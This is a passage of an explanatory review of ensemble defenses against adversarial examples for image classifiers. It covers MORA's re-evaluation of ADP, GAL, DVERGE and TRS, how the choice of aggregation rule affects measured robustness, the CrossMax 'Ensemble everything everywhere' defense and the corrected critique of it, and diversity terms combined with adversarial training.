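| ADP, 3 members | 92.9 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ADP, 8 members | 93.5 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| GAL, 3 members | 89.4 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GAL, 5 members | 90.9 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 23.9 | 16.1 |
| GAL, 8 members | 92.5 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 92.0 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
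| DVERGE, 5 members | 92.4 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.7 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| TRS, 3 members | 70.0 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| TRS, 8 members | 73.0 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

AutoAttack, often the standard test for single networks, overestimated the robustness of several of these ensembles. It left the eight-member GAL ensemble with ten points more accuracy than MORA did. Two other attacks that combine many methods left accuracy at 36.5% and 35.3%, although one of them could take up to 12,000 steps. The basic version of MORA lowered accuracy to 28.7% in 500 steps.

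The nominal column makes some of the declines look too large. The 29.1% listed for three-member ADP matches neither the 48.4% that Pang and colleagues reported under PGD nor the 9.3% in the DVERGE paper. Most of the fall from 29.1% came from running PGD properly, which alone brought accuracy down to 6.0%. MORA's result for ADP agrees with the 2020 re-evaluation.

The same caution applies to DVERGE and GAL. The DVERGE paper reported 37.4% accuracy for three DVERGE members under PGD, not 47.4%. From that starting point, MORA lowered accuracy by about 12 points instead of 22. For eight GAL members, the DVERGE paper reported 38.8%, which makes the drop 11 points instead of 29. The trained networks may have differed between the studies, so neither starting point is certain. MORA's own results don't depend on the starting point, because each is a direct count of the images still classified correctly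 under attack.

The results for TRS are weak evidence about the ensembles in the original paper. The retrained three-member version had only 70.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 14.0% under PGD, compared with 86.7% and 50.5% originally, so the training evidently differed in some way. MORA lowered the retrained version's accuracy by six points more than PGD did. It is unknown how much MORA would lower the accuracy of an ensemble as accurate as the original.

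Accuracy under the strongest attack rose with the number of members for all four defenses. For DVERGE, it more than doubled between three members and eight. For ADP, it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

These figures are all for an epsilon of 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by up to about 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. At 0.02, most of the ensembles had accuracies at or near zero. On CIFAR-100, most were already that low at 0.01.

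### The same members under three rules

Yu, Gao and Xu attacked every ensemble under all three aggregation rules without retraining its members. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy under PGD and the second is accuracy under the strongest version of MORA, again at 0.01:

| Ensemble | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 6.0 / 0.3 | 9.3 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.2 |
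| GAL, 8 members | 53.4 / 27.4 | 49.6 / 20.2 | 53.7 / 30.7 |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 44.5 / 25.3 | 31.5 / 22.9 | 38.0 / 36.8 |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 59.1 / 55.6 | 53.7 / 46.1 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| TRS, 8 members | 18.0 / 15.6 | 14.6 / 10.7 | 19.2 / 18.2 |

ADP's results show that the rule for combining members' outputs can hide an ensemble's weakness. With the same three networks, its nominal accuracy was 41.6% under a vote, 29.1% with averaged probabilities and 3.4% with averaged logits. All three versions classified about 92–93% of unaltered images correctly, but none kept more than 0.3% accuracy under MORA. An ordinary attack on the averaged logits would have revealed the weakness.

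Averaging logits instead of probabilities changes the classifier, so a collapse with averaged logits would not by itself prove that the version with averaged probabilities was weak. MORA shows that it was by breaking each version directly.

The gap between PGD and MORA helps separate the two reasons attacks stall. For three DVERGE members, the gap is 19 points with averaged probabilities and about one point with averaged logits, so the softmax inside each member seems to account for nearly all of PGD's shortfall against that ensemble. For eight GAL members, the gap is 26 points with averaged probabilities and 23 with averaged logits. Removing the inner softmax barely helped PGD there, as expected if the members' gradients cancel. ADP has no gradient penalty, and PGD broke it easily once the softmax was removed. The results therefore fit the actual design of the defenses better than they fit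 the description in section 3.2.

MORA's advantage over AutoAttack also almost disappeared with averaged logits. The eight-member GAL ensemble kept 30.9% under AutoAttack and 30.7% under the strongest version of MORA. The basic version was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 31.5%. An evaluator who averages logits may therefore not need a special attack for ensembles if the test includes AutoAttack.

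Averaging logits also gave the most robust ensembles wherever the members themselves were fairly robust. For an ensemble of three DVERGE members, averaging logits instead of probabilities raised accuracy under the strongest attack by more than 11 points. This is surprising because logits have no upper limit. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) argues against averaging them because an attacker can exploit this by driving one member's score for a wrong class very high.

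A possible explanation is that removing the limit also helps the members that are still right. Suppose three members have margins of 10, −2 and −2 on a two-class task. Voting gives the wrong class, and so does averaging probabilities, because the true class averages only 0.41. Averaging logits gives the right class, because the average margin is +2. Removing the limit can help or hurt, depending on which members an attacker can move furthest, and it seems to have helped DVERGE.

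Voting was the least robust decision rule for most of the ensembles, even though an attack on it has to fool more members. It had some reputation for strength, and *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) recommends it in its title. But a vote ignores confidence, so a member that is barely wrong counts as much as one that is confidently right. MORA used a softened version of the vote, which let the attack find the members that were easiest to fool.

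The choice of rule mattered much less for certified robustness, which does not depend on whether an attack finds a useful gradient. Horváth and colleagues compared four rules for ensembles of networks trained on noisy images. The average certified radius was 0.541 with averaged logits, 0.540 with averaged probabilities, 0.538 with weighted logits and 0.529 with voting.

Newer defenses also average logits. *E-SMAD* (2026) averages those of an ensemble of student networks, on the grounds that this preserves each student's relative confidence in the different classes and smooths the decision boundaries. Averaging logits also removes one obstacle to testing the defense.

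### What survived, and what later work made of it

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble was the most robust, keeping 55.6% accuracy with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with averaged logits. With averaged logits, all the attacks that Yu, Gao and Xu tried gave results within about a percentage point of each other, including AutoAttack, which has one component that needs no gradients. This agreement is good evidence that 60.5% is close to the ensemble's true robustness at an epsilon of 0.01.

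In the DVERGE paper's own tests, adversarially trained ensembles were still more robust at this epsilon, though less accurate on unaltered images. MORA also tested adversarially trained DVERGE members. A later section covers those results.

Jun Zhu, one of ADP's authors, has since co-written the floating-point analysis with Yunrui Yu, its first author and also an author of MORA. The analysis cites, without disputing, MORA's finding that attacks still overestimated the robustness of ADP, GAL and DVERGE. It tests the rounding explanation only on single networks, so it does not establish how much of the overestimate for ensembles comes from rounding.

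Researchers have continued to develop diversity losses. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes work on ensemble defenses as focused mainly on designing them. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds ensembles of compact networks and offers ADP, GAL and DVERGE as interchangeable training losses. With ResNet-18 members, accuracy with these three and a fourth option differs by less than two points on every measure. Its GAL loss, unlike the original, also rewards members for making different predictions. A result for "GAL" in a recent paper may therefore concern a different penalty from the one that MORA attacked.

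Later attacks exposed similar weaknesses in other ensembles. *CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on five security datasets covering network intrusions, malware and Twitter spam. Attacks that combined several methods or transferred examples from several models easily defeated simple ensemble defenses. The paper proposes adversarial training with tuned member weights as a remedy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ensemble built inside a single network from 62% to 11% at 8/255.

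## An ensemble inside one network: the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

*Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed the ensemble whose accuracy Zhang and colleagues cut from 62% to 11%. All of its members are inside one network. An image classifier passes an image through a sequence of layers, and normally only the last layer gives an answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attached a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer and treated these classifiers as members of an ensemble. They reported accuracies close to or above the best published results at an epsilon of 8/255, without adversarial training.

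### Several resolutions and many layers

The network receives four versions of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. If $d_i$ is one of these resolutions, the corresponding version is

$$x_i=\mathrm{up}\big(\mathrm{down}(x,d_i)+n_i\big)+n'_i ,$$

where "down" shrinks the image, "up" enlarges it again, and $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are random noise. The defense also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. It stacks the four versions into one input with 12 color channels instead of the usual three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye. Because the noise and shifts are random, the network can give different answers to the same image.

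"Ensemble everything everywhere" started with a ResNet152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on these stacks for a few passes through the CIFAR images. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had to be small because higher rates produced networks that were accurate but not robust. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

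Transfer tests on a ResNet152 without the multi-resolution input support using the intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the last layer's prediction at 8/255 and read out the predictions of all the other layers. Accuracy fell only slightly except in the very last layers, which were also the only ones where the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose. When they attacked individual layers at various depths, each attack reduced accuracy at its target layer to zero, but most of the accuracy loss was in or near that layer. Early, middle and late layers formed three rough groups, and attacks on one group did not generally fool the other two.

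Each attack in this test of transfer within an ensemble targeted one layer. Another experiment in the same paper attacked the combined output. When the ensemble averaged the layers' logits, it lost its robust accuracy at an epsilon of around 3/255, about the same as the last layer alone. Low transfer between layers therefore gave the averaged ensemble little or no protection. With CrossMax, a different aggregation rule, some accuracy remained at 5/255.

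### CrossMax on a small example

CrossMax should prevent a single member from dominating the result. Let $z_{l,k}$ be the logit that layer $l$ gives to class $k$. The rule has three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's favorite class scores 0: $a_{l,k}=z_{l,k}-\max_j z_{l,j}$.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it: $b_{l,k}=a_{l,k}-\max_m a_{m,k}$.
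3. For each class, take the $r$-th highest of the remaining scores across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median in the last step when the members are separate networks of similar quality. For layers, the released code takes the third-highest score.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a dog so that the last of three layers strongly favors "cat". With three layers, the median is the second highest score:

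| | dog | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle layer, logits | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Last layer, logits | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| **Plain mean** | **4** | **6.3** | **0** |
| Early layer after step 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Middle layer after step 1 | 0 | −5 | −7 |
| Last layer after step 1 | −14 | 0 | −15 |
| Early layer after step 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle layer after step 2 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
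| Last layer after step 2 | −14 | 0 | −11 |
| **CrossMax** | **0** | **−2** | **−3** |

The plain mean gives "cat" and CrossMax gives "dog". Raising the last layer's logit for "cat" from 15 to 1,000 would not change the CrossMax result. To change it, the attacker also has to make "cat" score higher than "dog" in another layer.

The example also shows how CrossMax can mislead an attack that follows gradients. The score for "dog" is exactly 0 as long as two layers rank that class first, so small changes to the image do not change it. The score for "cat" depends only on the early layer, where "cat" trails "dog" by 2, so its gradient does not guide the attack toward changing the middle layer. The score for "truck" is the middle layer's −7 minus the early layer's −4, so an attack can raise it by making the early layer favor "dog" more strongly, which is the opposite of what the attacker needs.

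In general, the final score of a class is the gap between two layers' values:

$$\mathrm{score}_k=a_{(r),k}-a_{(1),k},$$

where $a_{(r),k}$ is the $r$-th highest value of $a_{l,k}$ across the layers. All other layers drop out of the gradient, and the two that remain can change as the image changes. The formula also means that a class can score well because layers agree that it is unlikely. If the early and middle layers had both given "truck" a value of −4, it would have tied with "dog".

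CrossMax greatly increased measured robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that an ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet-18s reached 22% accuracy with CrossMax at an epsilon of 4/255, compared with 4% when they took the median of the raw logits and 0% when they swapped the first two steps of CrossMax. The members were the same each time, so CrossMax had either made the ensemble harder to fool or made the attack less effective. The MORA results had already shown that an aggregation rule can weaken an attack without making the ensemble more robust.

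### The reported scores

For the main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomized models. At 8/255, they reported these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks, merged with CrossMax | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1 | 51.3 |
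| Best earlier result, with adversarial training | 73.7 | 42.7 |

The 71.9% figure is for an ensemble of three separately trained networks, each of which is already an ensemble of layers. It comes from only 128 test images, so the margin of error is about eight points either way.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" gives two reasons to think that the scores did not come from gradient masking. One is an ablation on CIFAR-100 that replaced parts of CrossMax and attacked the network again. Accuracy was 57.8% with the full rule and 39.1% when a mean replaced the last step. The paper argues that masking would have led to a much larger drop.

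This evidence is weak, partly because the network in this experiment had received light adversarial training, which can itself provide robustness. The measurements were also noisy. A plain mean of the logits and a mean taken after step 1 always choose the same class, because step 1 subtracts the same amount from every class in a layer, yet their reported accuracies were 40.6% and 48.4%.

The other reason was that attacks on the network produced recognizable pictures. Starting from a plain gray image and following the gradient toward "apple" gave something that looked like an apple, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network gives noise. Adversarially trained networks often have such gradients too. But these demonstrations allowed very large changes, up to 128/255 when they started from a photograph, so they provide little evidence about what an attack can do within 8/255. Zhang and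 colleagues also point to an earlier defense, ME-Net, that had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

### A test with planted adversarial examples

Zhang and colleagues revised their evaluation of the defense in February 2025. Their team included Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, and Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 re-evaluation of ADP. They trained a ResNet152 with the defense's official code. It correctly classified 88.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 61.8% under AutoAttack, in line with the results published alongside the code. The larger models behind the highest scores were not public, so nobody outside the original project could attack them.

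They first checked whether the original attack was strong enough, using a method that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The test plants adversarial examples in a copy of the defense and counts how many the attack finds:

1. Take the trained network and replace the parameters of its final layer with random ones.
2. Retrain that layer on an artificial two-class task so that every test image has a neighbor within epsilon that belongs to the other class. Adjust the layer so that random search does not easily find these neighbors.
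3. Run the original attack on the modified network.

If the attack fails in step 3, the attack is at fault, because an adversarial example is certain to exist. The original attack passed this test on only 60% of images. Because it missed 40% of the examples known to exist, its failures cannot support a claim that the defense is robust. The 60% figure does not measure the defense's true accuracy, since the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

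Plots of the loss around an image suggested two causes. The surface was full of sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random noise and shifts constant. A large dip remained, where an attack could get stuck.

### Attacking a version without CrossMax

The main step in their attack was to replace CrossMax with a plain mean of the layers' logits. They ran PGD on this simpler model, then submitted the resulting images to the real defense. The simpler model has the same parameters, so an attacker with full knowledge of the defense can always build it. In the example above, the mean gives the attack a gradient from all three layers. Tramèr and colleagues had used a similar shortcut against EMPIR, attacking an average instead of a vote.

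On average, images made this way raised the real defense's loss more than images from a direct attack on it. This was a sign that CrossMax masked the gradients.

To deal with the randomness, they computed each gradient several times with fresh noise and shifts and followed the average, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table shows accuracy in percent at 8/255 as they added each improvement:

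| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD on the full defense | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the version with a mean | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Ordinary PGD with 500 steps was already stronger than AutoAttack, probably because so many steps partly average out the randomness. On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax caused the largest single drop, 21 points. The tuning in the last row included more steps, up to 100 gradient samples per step, and a margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

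These results come from 100 test images per dataset. Zhang and colleagues repeated each measurement ten times, and the results typically varied by two or three points. The choice of images adds a standard error of about three points to the 11.3% and five to the 61.8%. Both sources of error are far too small to explain a fall of 50 points.

Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had evaluated the defense separately, and the revised report includes their attack. Theirs also replaces CrossMax with a mean and averages over the randomness, but it uses a version of PGD from AutoAttack. It first searches within three times the permitted epsilon, then within twice epsilon, and spends the last 40% of its steps within epsilon itself. The wider search helps it find a promising direction before the limit tightens. With 1,000 steps, it reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Combining the two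 attacks gave 10.9% and 13.6%, barely lower than the better attack alone. The small gain suggests that these figures may be close to the networks' true robust accuracy.

Randomness appears to play the same role in SAFER, another defense, from *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). SAFER weights its predictions on randomly altered inputs by their estimated reliability. When an attack averaged its gradients over the alterations, this weighting did no better than a plain mean.

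### The bug in the first critique

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr posted an earlier version of their evaluation, titled *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, in November 2024. It reported accuracy near zero, but its attack broke the rules of the test. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes how the mistake came to light.

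The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one. Within a round, the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But from the second round onward, the starting image was already altered, so the changes added up. When Fort ran the code, the largest change to a pixel was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds could produce changes of up to 160/255. One image that Fort published has a change of 83/255, which is plainly visible.

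Fort noticed the problem in December 2024, when a separate implementation that tracked the size of the perturbations failed to reproduce the published results. Jie Zhang agreed with the diagnosis on December 10, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The corrected report appeared in February 2025 with a new title. It opens with an account of the bug, which had made the perturbations ten times too large, and thanks Fort for finding it. Its conclusion now says that the defense's robustness was "overclaimed", where the first version called the defense "not robust".

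For the new PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and measured them with a separate program that compares each image with the unaltered one. This check would have caught the original error because it does not depend on the attack's own records.

The correction raised the defense's measured accuracy from near zero to between 11% and 14%, still far below the 48% and 62% measured under AutoAttack. Fort was right that the first critique had overstated the damage, but the correction did not change the central finding that CrossMax and the randomness had hidden adversarial examples within the permitted limit.

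### Fort's response and an independent reproduction

Fort maintains that the defense has "non-trivial" robustness. Fort ran adaptive attacks within the correct limit on a stronger model that combined all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues tested a different model, so this result does not contradict their 13.8%. Fort's result is less certain, since the note does not report the number of test images or describe the attack in detail. An accuracy of 20% is less than half of the 46% to 48% originally reported for CIFAR-100 without adversarial training.

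Fort also questions whether all successful attacks should count as failures. In a November 2024 lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. The audience mostly labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. Perhaps some changes within 8/255 alter what a small, blurry picture appears to show.

Two images are too few to tell how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found recognizable changes in some of their own adversarial examples, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, but not in others. Ambiguous pictures also cannot explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10. The network that Zhang and colleagues attacked was wrong on almost 89% of images, while the best adversarially trained network in the original comparison kept 73.7% accuracy at the same epsilon. A network can therefore give the right answer throughout the permitted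 range for most images.

In the master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) independently reproduced the defense, first from the paper and then with the official code once it became available. The code included steps the paper had not mentioned, such as randomly shuffling the resolutions. Jabary trained networks with every combination of three additions: random noise and shifts, shuffling, and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone reduced robustness, and all three together worked best.

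The thesis calls the design promising but concludes that "zero-cost robustness" cannot be achieved without adversarial training. Its full evaluation covered only CIFAR-10, because the defense needed GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory. The small-perturbation attacks were FGSM and PGD, without the replacement of CrossMax that had proved effective. A high score under these attacks would have been weak evidence of robustness, but the defense already falls short against them and is unlikely to do better against stronger ones.

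## Does diversity help once members are adversarially trained?

Adversarial training makes each member somewhat robust. Diversity might add to this if it makes a single perturbation less likely to fool several members at once. In two studies that trained ensembles with and without a term based on the members' differences, the term added only about one percentage point. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training lowered accuracy under white-box attack at the usual epsilon.

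### DVERGE with adversarial training

In *DVERGE*, Huanrui Yang and colleagues trained each member on images distilled from the other members and also on PGD examples made against itself:

$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb E\Big[\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}L_i(x'_j,y_s)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_i(x_s+\delta,y_s)\Big].$$

They set $\lambda=1$ and compared the result with ensembles that used adversarial training alone (AT). The transfer attacks in the table came from ordinary surrogates at epsilon 0.03, and the last three columns give accuracy under white-box PGD, in percent:

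| Ensemble | Unaltered images | Transfer | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.02 | Epsilon 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 3 members | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 59.2 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE + AT, 3 members | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 44.1 |
| AT, 5 members | 78.6 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 59.5 | 48.5 |
| DVERGE + AT, 5 members | 83.4 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 59.2 | 42.2 |
| AT, 8 members | 79.4 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 48.9 |
| DVERGE + AT, 8 members | 85.0 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 40.8 |

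The combination was more accurate than adversarial training alone on unaltered images, under transfer attack and under white-box attack at 0.01. At 0.03, its white-box accuracy was four to eight points lower.

The combined ensemble's advantage under transfer attack comes from its higher accuracy before the attack. With eight members, transfer attacks lowered its accuracy by 8.2 points and the other ensemble's by 4.5. At epsilon 0.07, the combined ensemble was less accurate, at 57.9% compared with 63.9%. The tests of this combination also left out surrogates trained in the same way as the target, which had reduced the accuracy of DVERGE alone the most.

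*MORA* confirmed the white-box results with its stronger attack. At epsilon 0.03, with averaged probabilities, the accuracy of adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles under this attack fell from 42.7% with three members to 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Without adversarial training, larger DVERGE ensembles had been more robust.

Adversarial training also made the ensembles easier to evaluate. Without it, PGD overestimated a three-member ensemble's accuracy by 19 points at epsilon 0.01. With it, accuracy under PGD was only about two points higher than under MORA at epsilon 0.03, and accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.1 points of MORA's. Majority voting was still hard to evaluate. When the same three adversarially trained members voted, their accuracy was 55.4% under PGD, but 40.0% under AutoAttack and 38.2% under MORA.

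### Why the larger ensembles did worse

The form of the training loss probably explains this. Each member's loss has one diversity term for every other member but only one adversarial term. With $\lambda=1$, diversity therefore gets twice the weight of adversarial training in an ensemble of three and seven times the weight in an ensemble of eight. Yang and colleagues point out that adding members thus shifts the emphasis from adversarial training to diversity.

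Two results support the explanation that extra members simply weaken the adversarial training. Halving $\lambda$ for the eight-member ensemble lowered accuracy on unaltered images and raised accuracy under strong attacks. In the *MORA* tests, going from three members to eight raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.8% to 86.7% and lowered accuracy under attack by a similar amount. Dividing the sum by the number of other members would test this explanation directly, but neither paper reports doing so.

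Yang and colleagues also suggest that the networks have limited capacity, so learning robust features leaves less room for diverse non-robust ones. This may explain why each member has to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but not why adding members should make the ensemble less robust, since each new member adds its own capacity.

Adversarial training alone also used examples made against the whole ensemble, while the combination used examples made against each member. Yang and colleagues chose whichever worked better in each case, so this difference probably does not explain the lower robustness.

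Yu, Gao and Xu were surprised by the decline and concluded that forming larger ensembles can harm robustness, but their evidence covers only DVERGE combined with adversarial training. In the DVERGE paper's PGD tests, ensembles with adversarial training alone improved slightly with size, from 48.2% accuracy at 0.03 with three members to 48.9% with eight.

### Splitting the ensemble's loss

In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked how to define diversity when an attacker chooses the input. They start by taking the members' average loss when the attacker perturbs the image separately for each member, and subtracting the ensemble's loss when the attacker must use one perturbation against all of them. A larger difference means the ensemble gains more from combining its members.

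Calculating this difference exactly is NP-hard even for two networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof uses a network $g$ whose output an attacker can push to its maximum only if a given logical formula has a solution. One member outputs the smaller of $g$ and an extra input, and the other outputs the smaller of $g$ and the negative of that input. No perturbation can raise their average above zero, but an attacker can push each member to the maximum separately if the formula has a solution. Calculating the difference would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard hard problem.

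Guo and colleagues therefore treat each member as linear near the image. Take members that output a single number $f_j$, and let the loss be the squared distance from the correct value $y$. Write $e_j=|f_j(x)-y|$ for a member's error on the unaltered image and $G_j$ for the size of its gradient. Under a limit on each pixel, $G_j$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Under a Euclidean limit, it is the gradient's length. The worst perturbation then produces a loss of $(e_j+\epsilon G_j)^2$. With bars for the averaged ensemble, the decomposition is

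$$(\bar e+\epsilon\bar G)^2=\frac1N\sum_j(e_j+\epsilon G_j)^2-D_{\text{pred}}-D_{\text{grad}}-D_{\text{cross}},$$

where

$$D_{\text{pred}}=\frac1N\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2,\qquad D_{\text{grad}}=\epsilon^2\Big(\frac1N\sum_jG_j^2-\bar G^2\Big),$$

$$D_{\text{cross}}=2\epsilon\Big(\frac1N\sum_je_jG_j-\bar e\,\bar G\Big).$$

Prediction diversity, $D_{\text{pred}}$, measures how much the members disagree about the unaltered image. Gradient diversity, $D_{\text{grad}}$, is large when the members' gradients are large but partly cancel when averaged. Cross diversity, $D_{\text{cross}}$, depends on both the members' errors and their gradients. As epsilon grows, the gradient and cross terms matter more.

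The formula explains why gradients at right angles, whose cosine is zero, helped in only some of the earlier two-pixel examples. Under a limit on each pixel, members with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have $G=1$, and so does their average, so the gradient diversity is zero. Members with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each have $G=2$, but their average has $G=1$, so the gradient diversity is $3\epsilon^2$. Guo and colleagues make a similar point with two pairs of linear members that have the same cosine and the same average individual loss, but ensemble losses of 8 and about 7.2.

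They also trained up to 12 small networks independently to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. As the ensemble grew, its loss under attack kept falling, although the average cosine and the average individual loss hardly changed. The average cosine, which is close to what GAL penalizes, therefore does not capture part of the benefit of combining networks.

The decomposition does not imply that more diversity makes an ensemble more robust, because its terms are not independent. If both members in the second two-pixel pair are exactly right on the unaltered image, then under attack the average individual loss is $4\epsilon^2$, the diversity is $3\epsilon^2$ and the ensemble's loss is $\epsilon^2$. Doubling both gradients multiplies all three by four, so the ensemble becomes more diverse but less robust. A diversity term can be expected to help only if the members' individual losses stay about the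 same.

For two classes, cross-entropy loss and averaged logits, the corresponding result is

$$\bar L=\frac1N\sum_jL_j-\epsilon(1-\bar p_y)\Big(\frac1N\sum_jG_j-\bar G\Big)-\frac1N\sum_jD_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,p_j).$$

All losses and probabilities here are computed under attack, with a separate perturbation for each member and another for the ensemble. The last term, the cross diversity, grows as the members' predictions on their own adversarial examples move away from the ensemble's prediction on the ensemble's adversarial example.

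### Orthogonal predictions on attacked images

This result led Guo and colleagues to move ADP's penalty from unaltered images to adversarial ones. They call the method AdvEOAP, for adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions. At each training step, PGD makes a separate adversarial example $x+\delta_j$ against every member. The loss is the members' ordinary adversarial training loss minus $\lambda\Gamma$, where

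$$\Gamma=H\Big(\frac1N\sum_jp_j(x+\delta_j)\Big)+\alpha\log\det(A^\top A).$$

The columns of $A$ are the members' probabilities for the wrong labels, as in ADP, but each column is rescaled to sum to 1 instead of to have length 1. The penalty favors members that attacks mislead toward different wrong classes, such as "cat" for one and "truck" for another. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attacked members trained with the penalty predicted a wider range of wrong classes than those trained without it.

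Each $\delta_j$ is made for one member, so the penalty compares the members' outputs on different images. An attacker targeting the combined output submits one image to all members, and $\Gamma$ does not directly reward different outputs on that image.

The CIFAR-10 test used eight ResNet-20s at an epsilon of 0.03. AutoPGD in this table is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that chooses its own step size. Accuracies are in percent:

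| Training | PGD, 20 steps | AutoPGD | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, no diversity term | not reported | 50.8 | not reported | not reported |
| AT with ADP's penalty on unaltered images | 46.8 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| AdvEOAP | 53.0 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |

Under AutoPGD, AdvEOAP's penalty, which encourages diversity on attacked images, adds only 1.2 points over an ensemble with no diversity term. Its gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were about as small. AdvEOAP leads ADP by almost eight points under the same attack, but the ensemble with no diversity term leads ADP by 6.6. Most of AdvEOAP's lead seems to arise because ADP's penalty on unaltered images interferes with adversarial training.

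Even the 1.2-point gain is uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured it only under AutoPGD, and MORA lowered AdvEOAP's accuracy by a further 3.7 points. They do not report how far MORA would lower the accuracy of the version without the penalty, so part of the gain could be gradient masking. Another of their tests shows some sign of masking. It multiplied the averaged logits by a constant between 1 and 8 and kept the most damaging result. This scaling does not change the ensemble's decisions, yet accuracy under the test was 49.5%, compared with 53.0% under 20-step PGD. AutoAttack's 47.9% is lower than both and is the best estimate of the ensemble's robustness.

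Their results tables also omit accuracy on unaltered images. This matters because the DVERGE experiments show that an ensemble can gain several points of accuracy under attack by giving up accuracy on those images.

### Giving members different adversarial examples

In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Yian Deng and Tingting Mu took the members' differences as given and changed which examples each member learns from. Their method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, uses a probabilistic rule to assign the hardest ones to different members, and adds a penalty that targets the worst failures of individual members. They applied it to four existing ensemble defenses and reported improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks.

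Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they applied iGAT to adversarially trained ADP. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 12.4% under MORA and 12.1% under AutoAttack, about 30 points lower than for the same defense without iGAT. Adding iGAT also made accuracy far lower on MNIST. They trained iGAT for almost twice as many epochs on CIFAR-10 as the other methods, so a short training run is not the cause. Either their version differed from the original in some important way, or the reported improvements do not carry over to this setting.

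Deng and Mu also prove that an average of two networks makes fewer errors than a single network on certain pairs of images that are close together but belong to different classes. Such pairs are hard to separate after adversarial training, which makes a network's output change slowly as the image changes. The proof assumes that, in a large enough share of cases, a network is right about one image with a high score and wrong about the other with a lower score. For example, if one network gives an image's correct class 0.70 and the other gives it 0.45, narrowly preferring the wrong class, their average is 0.575 and the ensemble is right.

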